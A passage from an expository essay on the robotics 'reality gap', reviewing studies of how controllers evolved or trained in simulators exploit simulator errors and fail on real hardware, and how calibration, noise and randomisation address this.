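3. Train a second network to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current numbers and the action. It gives a probability distribution over possible next frames instead of a single forecast.
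4. Let this second network stand in for the game, and evolve a controller with 1,088 parameters inside it. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a normal distribution over controllers and shifts it towards the better ones.
5. Run the winner in the real game.

In some games during early runs, the controller moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually reaches situations unlike those in the recorded games, where the network's predictions are wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and says that an agent in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Ha and Schmidhuber had also let the controller read the network's internal state, which they compare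 to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To make this harder, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted a setting called temperature, τ, which controls how randomly the simulator picks the next frame from its predicted distribution. At τ = 1 it follows the distribution as trained. Lower values make it nearly deterministic, and higher ones make the fireballs less predictable. They evolved a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games:

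| Temperature τ | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The first row shows a useless simulator more than an exploited one, although its nearly perfect simulated score and worse-than-random real score make it look like the most dramatic exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at τ = 0.1 the simulated monsters fail to shoot, whatever the player does. Almost any controller would survive there, so selection had no meaningful differences in score to act on, and the winner was little better than an arbitrary controller. The vanishing fireballs are much better evidence of exploitation, because only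 particular movements produced them.

The controller scored best in the real game at τ = 1.15, a setting that made the simulator more random than its training had. It also did better in the real game than in the simulated one. This complicates the argument for matching, since a deliberate departure from the best-fitting simulator improved the transfer. At τ = 1.30, however, the simulated game was so hard that the evolved controller did worse in both games, although its results varied less.

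Doom is itself a program, so this experiment doesn't show how controllers perform on physical machines. The most systematic evidence on that comes from small wheeled robots.

### Robot swarms

Mauro Birattari's group in Brussels designs controllers for swarms of many identical robots that work together without a leader. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues compared nine methods of neuro-evolution, the evolution of neural networks. The simplest, EvoStick, keeps the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and replaces the rest with mutated copies of them. The other eight were versions of three more sophisticated algorithms, including CMA-ES.

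A tenth method, Chocolate, has far less freedom. It combines six hand-written behaviours, such as moving towards a light or away from neighbours, with six conditions for switching between them, such as being on black floor. Hasselmann and colleagues also included RandomWalk, which no search had optimised in any way. Each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

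The methods had to solve five tasks without manual adjustment. In one, the swarm had to gather on either of two black patches. In another, robots had to shuttle between food sources and a nest. Each method produced ten designs for each task, with 200,000 simulation runs per design, for a total of 100 million runs across all methods. The group then tested the designs on 20 real e-pucks, robots seven centimetres across, in an arena of about five square metres.

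In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, sometimes better, and all methods clearly beat RandomWalk. On the real robots, the performance of all nine neuro-evolutionary methods dropped sharply, leaving them only marginally better than RandomWalk and significantly worse than Chocolate, whose performance dropped much less. The few differences between the nine also disappeared, so the sophisticated algorithms had no advantage over EvoStick.

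This result directly supports the third premise of the argument for matching, that solutions which rest on a simulator's errors fail on the hardware. The anecdotes about digital evolution couldn't support it, since nobody had built the solutions. The result also shows that ordinary care is not enough to prevent these failures. The group had based its models of the robots' sensors and motors on measurements from real e-pucks, and had added noise and varied the starting positions, as researchers usually do to improve transfer.

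RandomWalk scored about the same in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator is reasonably faithful and that the networks failed because the search had overfitted them to peculiarities of the simulator. They suggest that Chocolate avoided this because its few building blocks limit overfitting.

RandomWalk is a useful control but a weak one. According to Hasselmann and colleagues, simulated robots slide past each other and along walls, while real ones get stuck, and the mismatch grows as more robots crowd into one area. RandomWalk mostly avoids crowds, but several of the tasks require them. Its stable score therefore shows that the simulator is accurate for robots that spread out, but not how accurate it is for robots that gather. A better control would be unselected neural networks that crowd together just as much. If those also did badly on the real robots,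 the simulator's inaccuracy alone would explain more of the collapse.

Still, Chocolate's controllers also had to gather robots, in the same simulator and on the same tasks, and they lost much less performance on transfer, which makes it hard to attribute the loss to the simulator alone. Chocolate searches a smaller space, but its building blocks were also written by people who knew the robots and may have avoided movements that don't work on real e-pucks. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller search space or the choice of building blocks protected it.

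### How badly the simulator predicts

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, pooled the results of seven studies to see how well simulated scores predict real ones. The collection contains 1,021 controllers from 18 design methods for 45 tasks, all designed in the same simulator and tested on real e-pucks. For each controller they computed

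$$\text{error} = \left(\frac{\text{predicted score} - \text{real score}}{\text{real score}}\right)^2$$

The median error was almost 26 for neuro-evolution, 0.1 for modular methods like Chocolate and 0.08 for human-designed controllers. Taking square roots gives a typical prediction error of about five times the real score for an evolved network and a little over a quarter of the real score for a human design. Dividing by the real score exaggerates the contrast, because networks that achieve almost nothing on the robots get enormous errors. Even so, the same simulator predicted the performance of modular and human-designed controllers fairly well and that of evolved networks very badly.

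Ligot and Birattari also measured how often the simulator correctly ranked two controllers from the same study. It ranked 47% of 43,520 pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. They call it a rank inversion when one controller does better in simulation and the other does better in reality. The example with two unequal halves produces rank inversions because the kind of candidate with the larger errors scores higher in simulation and lower in reality. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the simulator was right only 45% of the time for two controllers from the same family of methods, whose errors should be more alike.

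### A second simulator as mock reality

Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, tested whether the common explanation for the drop in performance on transfer, that reality is more complex than any simulation, is necessary. They designed controllers in one simulation model and evaluated them in a second, which they call a pseudo-reality. A pseudo-reality can be the same simulator with different amounts of noise in the sensors and wheels, as in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, so that neither model contains physics the other lacks.

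In the first experiment, the second model was chosen by trial and error to reproduce what earlier studies had seen on real robots. The networks from EvoStick again lost performance. In the foraging task, the difference was too large to be chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷). An earlier paper, *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (Ligot and Birattari, 2018), reports that the ranking of controllers can also reverse between two models.

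Ligot and Birattari chose the second model to produce the expected result, so their first experiment is weaker evidence about simulators in general. It still proves that a drop can occur without extra complexity, because one example is enough for that. In a second experiment, they drew many pseudo-realities at random from a range around the original model and got the same result, so the result didn't depend on their choice of model.

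They later applied the hand-picked model to the pooled data, most of which had not been used to choose it. For evolved networks, it cut the median error from almost 26 to 1, but an error of 1 still means that the prediction was off by as much as the real score. For modular and human designs, it made hardly any difference. It picked the better of two controllers 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original simulator. A second simulator can therefore be used to identify fragile controllers, but it is not yet much use for choosing between two.

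In his thesis, Ligot concludes that the reality gap is a problem of generalisation, like a machine-learning model doing well on its training data and badly on new cases. The experiments support him to the extent that a mismatch between two equally simple models was enough to cause a drop in performance. Adding detail to a simulator therefore helps only if it brings the simulator closer to the particular robot, and it uses computing time that could have gone into testing more candidates.

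The experiments don't show that complexity is harmless on real robots. For instance, two models that differ only in noise can't reproduce what happens when real robots jam against a wall.

### Wings with more and less lift than predicted

In the swarm experiments the robots' bodies were fixed. In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) evolved the body itself, a wing that flaps five times a second. The simulator divides the wing into flat blades with elastic joints and computes the force of the air on each blade. It leaves out wake capture, the extra force a wing can get from air disturbed by its previous stroke. The team searched for wings with high lift and low demands on the motor. They then built 13 evolved wings and three designed by hand, each for about one dollar and in about two hours, and measured their lift.

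They expected larger wings with more blades to transfer worse, because each blade adds its own error. To measure this, they defined a wing's complexity as the average of its number of blades and its span, each as a fraction of the largest value among the wings. Some of the results were:

| Wing | Complexity | Simulated lift (grams) | Measured lift (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design by hand | 0.49 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
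| Evolved wing A | 0.46 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Evolved wing C | 0.54 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| Evolved wing G | 0.62 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Evolved wing H | 0.71 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Evolved wing K | 0.82 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
| Evolved wing M | 0.92 | 13.9 | 4.4 |

Among the 13 evolved wings, the one with the lowest simulated lift, C, had the highest measured lift. The seven with a complexity of up to 0.62 averaged 5.0 grams in simulation and 6.9 in reality, while the six more complex ones averaged 11.3 and 3.1. The rank correlation between simulated and measured lift comes to about −0.65, so for these wings the simulator's ranking was worse than useless. (The team chose them to cover a wide range of complexity, and a different choice would give a different figure.)

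*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes such a correlation as one measure of transfer, and says that a value near zero indicates that the search exploited the simulator. That inference seems too quick, because the correlation can be low before any search. In the model above, the correlation between *s* and *f* across unselected candidates is 1/√(1+σ²), which is only 0.32 when σ = 3.

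The errors for the small wings are clearly plain inaccuracy, because selection favours errors that raise the score and these mostly lowered it. Rosser and colleagues attribute the additional lift to wake capture. A search can't select for an effect that its simulator leaves out, and if this one had selected for lift alone, it would probably have discarded wing C. Simulator errors can therefore make a search miss good designs as well as lead it to bad ones.

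Rosser and colleagues offer two explanations for why the simulator overestimates the lift of the large wings. The small errors of the individual blades may compound, in which case the simulator would overestimate the lift of any large wing, or evolution may have fitted these particular wings to the simulator's inaccuracies. In either case, a search for lift would favour large wings partly because of the simulator's errors. Correcting for size would solve the problem if the first explanation is right, but the second would require a better model of the air. None of the three hand-designed wings had a complexity above 0.49, so the measurements can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Testing a few large wings that evolution had not selected would help to settle it, and each would cost a dollar and take two hours.

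## Calibrating the simulator against the hardware

Premise 4 of the argument for matching is that bringing a simulator closer to the hardware removes the differences that evolution can exploit. A direct test is to evolve controllers in several versions of one simulator, each matching the robot to a different degree, and compare the best controllers on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues did this in 1995 with their Khepera simulator, changing only the amount of noise.

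### Too little noise and too much

A real Khepera's sensor readings and wheel speeds vary even when nothing around it changes. Jakobi and colleagues measured this variation and made three versions of the simulator: one without noise, one with roughly normally distributed noise of the measured standard deviation, and one with twice that standard deviation. In each version, they evolved neural networks for two tasks.

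For obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena containing four cylinders. For light seeking, it had to reach a desk lamp from the other end of a longer arena. The fitness functions were

$$F_{\text{avoid}} = V\left(1-\sqrt{D}\right), \qquad F_{\text{light}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t d_t^2}$$

*V* is the summed speed of the wheels, *D* is the summed difference between the left and right wheels (so that left turns cancel right turns), and *d*ₜ is the distance from the lamp at time step *t*.

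Each task had five evolutionary runs at each noise level, which makes 30 runs of 1,000 fitness tests each. The three researchers then ran the evolved networks on the real robot and gave each two marks out of ten. One mark was for how closely its behaviour on the robot corresponded to its behaviour in simulation, and the other was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation. The averages were:

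| Noise in the simulator | Correspondence, obstacle avoidance | Correspondence, light seeking | Quality, obstacle avoidance | Quality, light seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

In both tasks, correspondence was best with the measured amount of noise. Each setting had only five runs, so a two-point difference in one task could be luck. Across both tasks, the averages were 7.9 with measured noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with doubled noise. In a t-test on the individual marks, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was about 1 in 100 for measured versus no noise, and about 1 in 50 for measured versus doubled noise.

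The marks are a bigger worry because they are subjective. The researchers who gave them had built the simulator, and they don't describe any step to hide from themselves which version each network came from. They say it isn't clear what an objective score would look like. Good correspondence also doesn't mean a good robot, since the only 10 for correspondence went to a light seeker that they gave a 5 for quality.

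Two individual failures are more convincing than the averages because their causes are clear. One network, evolved without noise, always turned exactly ninety degrees when it met a wall. In simulation, this took the robot round the room forever and earned a good score. The real Khepera never responds the same way twice, so its turns were never quite ninety degrees and it couldn't settle into the circuit. The network ignored obstacles on one side, and the robot hit things.

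The other network, a light seeker evolved with doubled noise, depended on the noise to move forward. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. The network's inputs were divided into bands, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit and their readings fell into the lowest band. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band, and the robot drove forward. This hardly ever happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The network's mark for correspondence was 2, the lowest of all 30.

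A rough calculation shows how much doubling the noise could matter here. Suppose that the next band begins two standard deviations above the average reading, and that the two sensors' noise is independent. With the measured noise, each reading crosses the boundary in 2.3% of updates, so both cross together in about 0.05%. At ten updates a second, this happens about once in three minutes, or once in nine 20-second trials. With doubled noise, the boundary is one standard deviation away, each reading crosses it in 16% of updates, and both cross together about once every four seconds, or five times per trial.

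Noise beyond the measured level can also be a simulator artefact, and evolution exploited it just as it exploited the absence of noise. Jakobi and colleagues had suspected that this extra noise might help by blurring the simulator's other errors, but they call their evidence for this inconclusive.

All three versions of the simulator used the same fitted equations for the sensors and wheels, so the experiment can't show how much those fits contributed. Even on the Khepera, Jakobi and colleagues had difficulty simulating the interference between the infrared and ambient-light modes of its sensors.

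### Noise that the sensors share

The calculation above assumed independent noise in the two sensors, as robot simulators usually did. Meeden checked this assumption in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998) by placing two light sensors an inch apart and recording them for a minute. The correlation between their readings was 5% with a bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a darkened room. If the light seeker's two sensors had perfectly correlated noise at the measured level, they would cross the boundary together in 2.3% of updates, almost as often as with independent noise at twice that level. A simulator can therefore have the right amount of noise in every sensor and still be wrong in a way that evolution can exploit.

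Meeden split the noise into a part that all neighbouring sensors share and a part of each sensor's own. If the shared part varies evenly within ±*d* per cent of the reading and the sensor's own part within ±*i* per cent, the correlation between two similar sensors is about

$$\rho \approx \frac{d^2}{d^2+i^2}$$

She evolved networks that turn a Khepera towards a light, using either 5% independent noise or a combination of 3% shared and 2% independent noise, with ten trials of each. Both groups did much worse on the real robot, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. After she continued the evolution on the robot, the networks that had started with combined noise scored 0.795 on average and the others 0.763, a significant difference. At a noise level of 10%, the two noise models did about equally well.

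The comparison has a flaw, though. Independent variations partly cancel, so 3% and 2% combine to about 3.6%, not 5%. The combined model therefore had more realistic correlations and 28% less noise in each sensor than the 5% independent model, and either difference could explain the result. The 10% combination provides weak evidence that correlation matters. Its noise was about 7%, yet its networks finished with 0.770, slightly above those from the less noisy 5% independent model.

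### Fitting the parameters to recordings

For a robot arm or a legged robot, the constants that need fitting are mostly masses, friction coefficients and motor limits, and nobody can measure all of them directly. Calibration estimates them from recordings of the robot in motion:

1. Send the robot a sequence of commands and record how it moves, for instance with a motion-capture system.
2. Put the simulated robot in the same starting position and send it the same commands.
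3. Measure the distance between the recorded and the simulated movements.
4. Change the simulator's parameters and repeat from step 2 until the distance stops shrinking.

If θ stands for the parameters and *s*ₜ for the state at time *t*, the result is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \left\| s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) \right\|$$

*Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* applies this to a six-jointed robot arm. The recordings cover ten simple tasks. In two, the arm only moves, and in the other eight it also pushes an object such as a cube or cylinder. The error is the average distance between the real and simulated wrists, plus the distance between the final positions of the real and simulated objects.

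An evolutionary algorithm called differential evolution does the fitting. Its candidates are sets of simulator parameters, and it makes a new one from the best candidate so far and the difference between two random ones:

$$X' = X_{\text{best}} + F\,(X_1 - X_2)$$

*F* is a number between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm mixes *X′* with an existing candidate and keeps the mixture if its error is lower. The study fitted five physics engines this way, for each of ten tasks separately and for all ten together, with two sets of parameters. It ran each combination ten times, for 1,100 fits in all.

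Tuning 31 parameters brought the best error on each single task 14% to 91% below that of the best engine with default settings. With its defaults, PyBullet had an error of 491 on a rolling task, presumably because its object rolled far away, while the other four engines had errors of about 0.3. After tuning, PyBullet had the lowest error of all five, at 0.05.

These figures measure how well the simulator fits the recordings used to tune it. Fitting all ten tasks together is a harder test, because the arm had the same masses and motors in every task. If tuning had found the true values, one set of parameters should fit all ten tasks almost as well as ten separate sets. But the errors of the best separate fits total 0.62, while those of the best common fit total 1.74. The total for the best engine with default settings is 2.30, so tuning a single set of parameters reduced the error by only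 a quarter.

Part of this difference arises because the separate fits could use a different engine for each task, and because the common fit was a harder search with a limit on computing time. But the difference also suggests that parameters tuned for one task partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, and that these compensations don't carry over to other tasks.

Measuring only the final position of an object makes such compensation easy. An object that starts sliding at speed *v* on a floor with friction coefficient μ stops after a distance of

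$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A simulator that makes the object start 41% too fast and doubles its friction puts it in exactly the right place. Now tilt the floor by 15 degrees, which is steep enough to keep an object sliding if μ is below 0.27. If the true value is 0.2 and the fitted one 0.4, the real object keeps sliding and the simulated one stops.

Tuning more parameters didn't reliably help. With 57 parameters, the best error was lower in at most three of the 11 cases and higher in five. The larger set included the smaller one, so the worse results came mostly from failing to find the best values, and several fits ran out of computing time. The average run still improved in 35 of the 55 combinations of engine and task. The ten repeats also showed which parameters the recordings could determine. The fitted values for object friction and maximum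 joint speed were about the same each time, but those for maximum torque varied.

### Learning what the motors do

Tuning can change the parameters in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves. Aljalbout and colleagues note that tuning may not work when the equations rest on a fundamentally wrong assumption, such as treating a soft body as rigid. An alternative is to train a neural network on recordings and use it to replace or correct the part of the simulator that is wrong.

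In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) calibrated a simulator against ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Its rigid links and good bearings are easy to simulate, but its 12 joints are harder because each has a spring between the motor and the leg, its own control software and several delays. An earlier model of this type of joint had nearly a hundred parameters.

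Their replacement was a small network that predicts the torque at a joint. Its inputs are the joint's velocity and the difference between its actual and commanded position, each at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. To train it, they had the robot move its feet up and down in sine waves of varying size and frequency while someone pushed it. All 12 joints are identical, so less than four minutes of recording gave more than a million examples. Running the networks took about half of the simulator's computing time, but the simulator was still roughly a thousand times faster than the real robot.

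They then trained three walking controllers the same way, each with a different model of the joints. In the first model, a joint produces any commanded torque instantly. The second was a set of conventional equations that they had tuned by hand for more than a week. The controllers trained with these two models couldn't take a single step on the real robot without falling, and the robot's legs shook violently. The third model was the network, and the controller trained with it walked at an average speed within 2.2% of the commanded speed. Another controller, trained for fast running, reached 1.5 metres per second on the robot, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2.

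This is the best evidence for premise 4 so far, because only the joint model differed between the three controllers and the result was the difference between falling and walking. The search was reinforcement learning, not evolution, but it also raises a score that a simulator computes. The comparison also supports the weaker reading of "matching", that only some differences need to go. Hwangbo and colleagues used their controllers for over three months, during which the robot's weight changed by around two kilograms and one new drive had a spring three times stiffer than the original. The controllers kept working without any new calibration. (They had trained on 30 versions of the robot with randomly varied masses, which may explain some of this tolerance.)

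### Correcting the commands

The joint network needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used recordings of the whole body's movement to correct a simulator of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They wanted it to copy athletic movements from videos of people, such as a jump with a half turn in the air. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a controller in the uncorrected simulator to follow the movements.
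2. Run it on the real robot and record its commands and the resulting positions and velocities.
3. Replay the recorded commands in the simulator, and train a second network to adjust them so that the simulated robot moves like the real one. Large adjustments carry a penalty.
4. Build the second network into the simulator, leave it unchanged and continue training the controller there.
5. Run the controller on the real robot without the second network.

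In symbols, the corrected simulator is

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\left(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

where *f*_sim is the original simulator, *a*ₜ is the controller's command and π^Δ is the adjustment. Suppose that a joint on the real robot moves only 80% as far as the controller commands, while the simulated joint moves the full distance. The second network learns to reduce each command by 20%, so the simulated joint also falls short. The controller then learns to ask for 1.25 times the movement it needs. On the real robot, 80% of that is exactly right, which is why the robot doesn't need the second network.

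Gao and colleagues report that this method followed the movements more accurately than parameter calibration, domain randomisation (varying the simulator's parameters during training) and a network that corrects the simulator's predicted states. They found this on the real robot and in two tests that used a different simulator in place of reality. Because the method works by changing commands, it can reproduce weak motors well, but it can't produce a movement that no command would cause in the original simulator. If the real floor is slippery, for example, adjusting the leg commands may not make the simulated feet slide in the same way.

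### Navigation agents that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested how well a simulator predicts which controllers do better on the hardware, as Ligot and Birattari did with robot swarms. They used Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate buildings with a camera. A public competition in 2019 had used it to compare navigation programs. They made a 3D scan of a real room, loaded it into Habitat and ran nine trained agents along the same routes in the real room and the simulation. The test used three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, with five routes in each and three attempts per route. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

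They scored each agent in two ways. One was its success rate, the share of runs in which it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The other, SPL, also takes into account how direct the route was. For one run it is

$$\text{SPL} = S\,\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)}$$

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route taken. They then computed the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones.

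With the competition's settings, the correlation was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for the success rate. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that agents in Habitat slid along a wall when they drove into it, whereas the real robot has bump sensors that make it stop. Habitat recorded each slide as a straight line between the agent's old and new positions, even where that line passed through the wall, so agents could cut corners.

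Kadian and colleagues tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of noise in the agent's movements. The best version, with sliding off and no noise, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875 compared with the original settings. The number of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five, out of 36.

These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 simulator versions using the same nine agents and real runs on which they report the improvement. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to their choice of simulator as well. Still, switching off sliding has an obvious physical justification. The noise result is harder to accept, since real robots don't move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues took their noise model from measurements that other researchers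 had made on this type of robot, and they suspect that it didn't reflect the conditions in their room. A noise model based on measurements can therefore be worse than none, even though measured noise worked best for the Khepera.

The study is often relevant to choosing between finished controllers but less relevant to premise 4, because the agents stayed the same throughout and only the simulator that scored them changed. Three of the nine agents had trained with sliding on, which allows a rough check of its effect. On the real robot they averaged an SPL of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained with sliding off. The two groups' training also differed in noise, so this doesn't show that sliding helped, but there is no sign that it ruined the agents. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, which these averages hardly support.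 Agents trained without sliding also scored higher when the simulator allowed it, so some of the misleading scores came from lenient testing and not from anything the agents had learned to exploit.

### When the search leaves the recorded data

All of these methods fit the simulator to recorded movements. The search then looks for movements that score better, but these may be quite different from the recorded ones, and no one has checked the simulator's accuracy on them. A better search is likely to find movements that differ even more.

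Consider a swimming robot whose real drag at speed *v* is *v*² (in suitable units), while its simulator assumes drag of *cv*. Someone calibrates *c* on recordings spread evenly over speeds from 0 to *V*. The best fit is

$$\hat c = \arg\min_c \int_0^{V} (v^2 - cv)^2\,dv = \tfrac{3}{4}V$$

Fitting the simulator to recordings at speeds up to 1 gives a *c* of 0.75. The simulator is reasonably accurate for weak strokes. At a thrust of 0.5, it predicts a speed of 0.67, and the real speed is 0.71. If the search can use any thrust up to 9, it selects 9, for which the simulator predicts a speed of 12 but the real robot reaches 3.

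The experiments show some signs of this problem. Hwangbo and colleagues found that their recordings had to cover a wide range of frequencies, or the simulated robot began to oscillate unnaturally during training. Their network's average torque error was also larger on recordings of the trained controllers (0.97 newton metres) than on held-out data (0.74). But the error of the model with instant torque rose even more, from 3.55 to 5.74. The trained controllers' movements may simply have been harder to predict, so the network's larger error isn't clear proof that it was failing outside its training data.

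Researchers usually respond by running the winner on the hardware, adding the recording to the data, calibrating again and restarting the search. Aljalbout and colleagues make this the last step of their general recipe for transfer, and describe repeated calibration from real test runs as a recent trend. In the swimming example, the disappointing run provides recordings of speeds up to 3. The new value of *c* is 2.25, and the predicted top speed falls from 12 to 4. The real speed is still 3, so one extra round has removed most of the error. More rounds won't remove the rest because a straight line can't fit a curve, but a learned correction could remove it.

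Alternating collects data where the simulator predicts high scores, so it catches errors that make candidates look too good but misses errors that make them look too bad. If the simulator underrates a design, as happened with the best of the flapping wings, the search passes over it and nobody measures its real performance. In the example, the simulator's predictions for slow swimming are much too low after the second calibration. With a thrust of 1, the predicted speed is 0.44 and the real speed is 1.

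One way round this is to choose the measurements for what they reveal about the model, regardless of how well they score. In 2006, researchers tried this on a four-legged robot that had to work out the structure of its own body, a process known as self-modelling. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its program repeated this cycle 16 times:

1. Make a movement and record the tilt of the body.
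2. Use a search to find 15 different simulated bodies that would explain all the recordings so far.
3. Look for a movement for which these 15 models disagree most about what the sensors will read, and make that movement next.

Choosing movements in this way found the correct body structure more often than random movements did, with the same number of movements and a similar amount of computing. The researchers then used the best model to search for ways of walking. These gaits consistently moved the real robot forward without further trials on the hardware, although the distances differed from the predictions. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the same process produced a model with a shorter leg and a new gait to compensate.

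Disagreement between models only partly predicts their errors, with a rank correlation of 0.425 over 30 experiments. Models that share a false assumption can agree and all be wrong, and choosing movements by their disagreement would then not help the robot find the error. In this experiment, the search could change the arrangement and size of the limbs, but the remaining differences between the simulated and real gaits probably came partly from friction.

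## Hiding the simulator's errors with noise and randomisation

Calibration makes a simulator's errors smaller. In 1997 Jakobi proposed leaving the errors in place and varying them from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on an unrealistic feature of the simulator will then do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection should favour controllers that ignore it.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

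Jakobi argues that a simulator only has to be accurate about the things a controller uses. He starts by choosing a "base set", which is a set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is sufficient for the desired behaviour. How the wheels respond to commands might be one of them. A simulator also contains details with no basis in reality, which somebody had to fill in to make the program run. Jakobi calls these implementation aspects. In his account, a controller will transfer if it meets two conditions:

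- It is "base set exclusive", meaning that it relies on the base set alone and ignores the implementation aspects.
- It is "base set robust", meaning that it tolerates the differences between the modelled interactions and the real ones.

The second condition comes close to restating success, since a controller that tolerates every difference that matters will obviously work. The real proposal is a way to evolve controllers that meet both conditions:

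1. Choose a base set and model it, even if only roughly.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that no controller can score reliably by using it.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial, enough to cover the model's inaccuracies but not so much that no good controller evolves.

A fitness test averages the scores of several trials, so controllers that do well in all of them score highest. The simulation has to change between trials because a controller can learn to rely on noise that is present in every trial, as happened with the Khepera that needed doubled sensor noise to reach the lamp.

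In a technical report from March 1997, Jakobi wrote that controllers evolved in this way are "guaranteed" to cross the reality gap. The more careful journal version states that the random versions of a feature may still have something in common, and says only that we can be "extremely confident" that reliable controllers will ignore the feature.

### A T-maze without a junction

One of Jakobi's tests was a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drives down a corridor and passes a light on its left or right. At the T-junction at the end, it has to turn towards the side where the light was.

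His simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two tables with 152 numbers in total, and it contained no junction. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in the maze they return the same values as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi modelled only such corridors, and a trial went like this:

1. The robot drives down a corridor and receives a light signal from one side.
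2. After a certain distance, the program lifts the robot out, turns it by 90 degrees and puts it in the middle of a second corridor. It now faces a wall, with open space to its left and right.
3. The robot turns one way and drives on. Its score is the distance travelled, plus 100 if it chose the correct side.

The wall behind the robot is wrong. In the simulator it is solid, while in a real maze it has an opening where the robot has just come from. Jakobi made this stretch of wall useless to the controllers. When a sensor pointed at it, the simulator returned maximum values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. He also varied these features between trials:

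| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead |
| Error in the speed of the wheels | up to about 1 cm per second |

The variation in the last row belongs to the base set. It made the robot curve when it should have gone straight, so controllers had to correct its course. Jakobi varied the range of the infrared sensors for the same reason.

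Each fitness score was the average of ten trials of 15 simulated seconds. After about 1,000 generations, which took four hours of computing and would have taken 17 months on a real robot, the networks reliably scored close to the maximum. Jakobi ran one of them on a real Khepera 60 times in a row, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. The robot took the correct turn every time, even though the narrowest corridor was 2 centimetres narrower than any in the simulator.

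A second experiment used a camera that hangs from a frame and moves like a small wheeled robot. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square, under lamps flashing at different frequencies. Rather than model the lighting, Jakobi gave his simulator only three rules for pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 15: a pixel that points at a white shape reads between 14 and 15, one that points at a black wall reads between 0 and 13, and one that points at the floor or ceiling can read anything. Within these limits, the values flickered at random in some trials, depended on the camera's direction in others, and stayed constant in others.

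On the real machine, the evolved network found the triangle in 98 of 100 runs with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. Other researchers had earlier evolved controllers for the same task directly on the machine. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

These results show that a crude simulator can be good enough, which counts against the conventional view that transfer requires modelling everything. They are weaker evidence that the random variation made the controllers transfer, because Jakobi didn't evolve controllers in the same simulators without it. The comparison with the earlier camera controllers is also uneven, because Jakobi used a different type of network. He first tried the earlier type in his simulator, but switched after repeated runs produced no reliable controller.

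### Domain randomisation, and why an exact exploit stops paying

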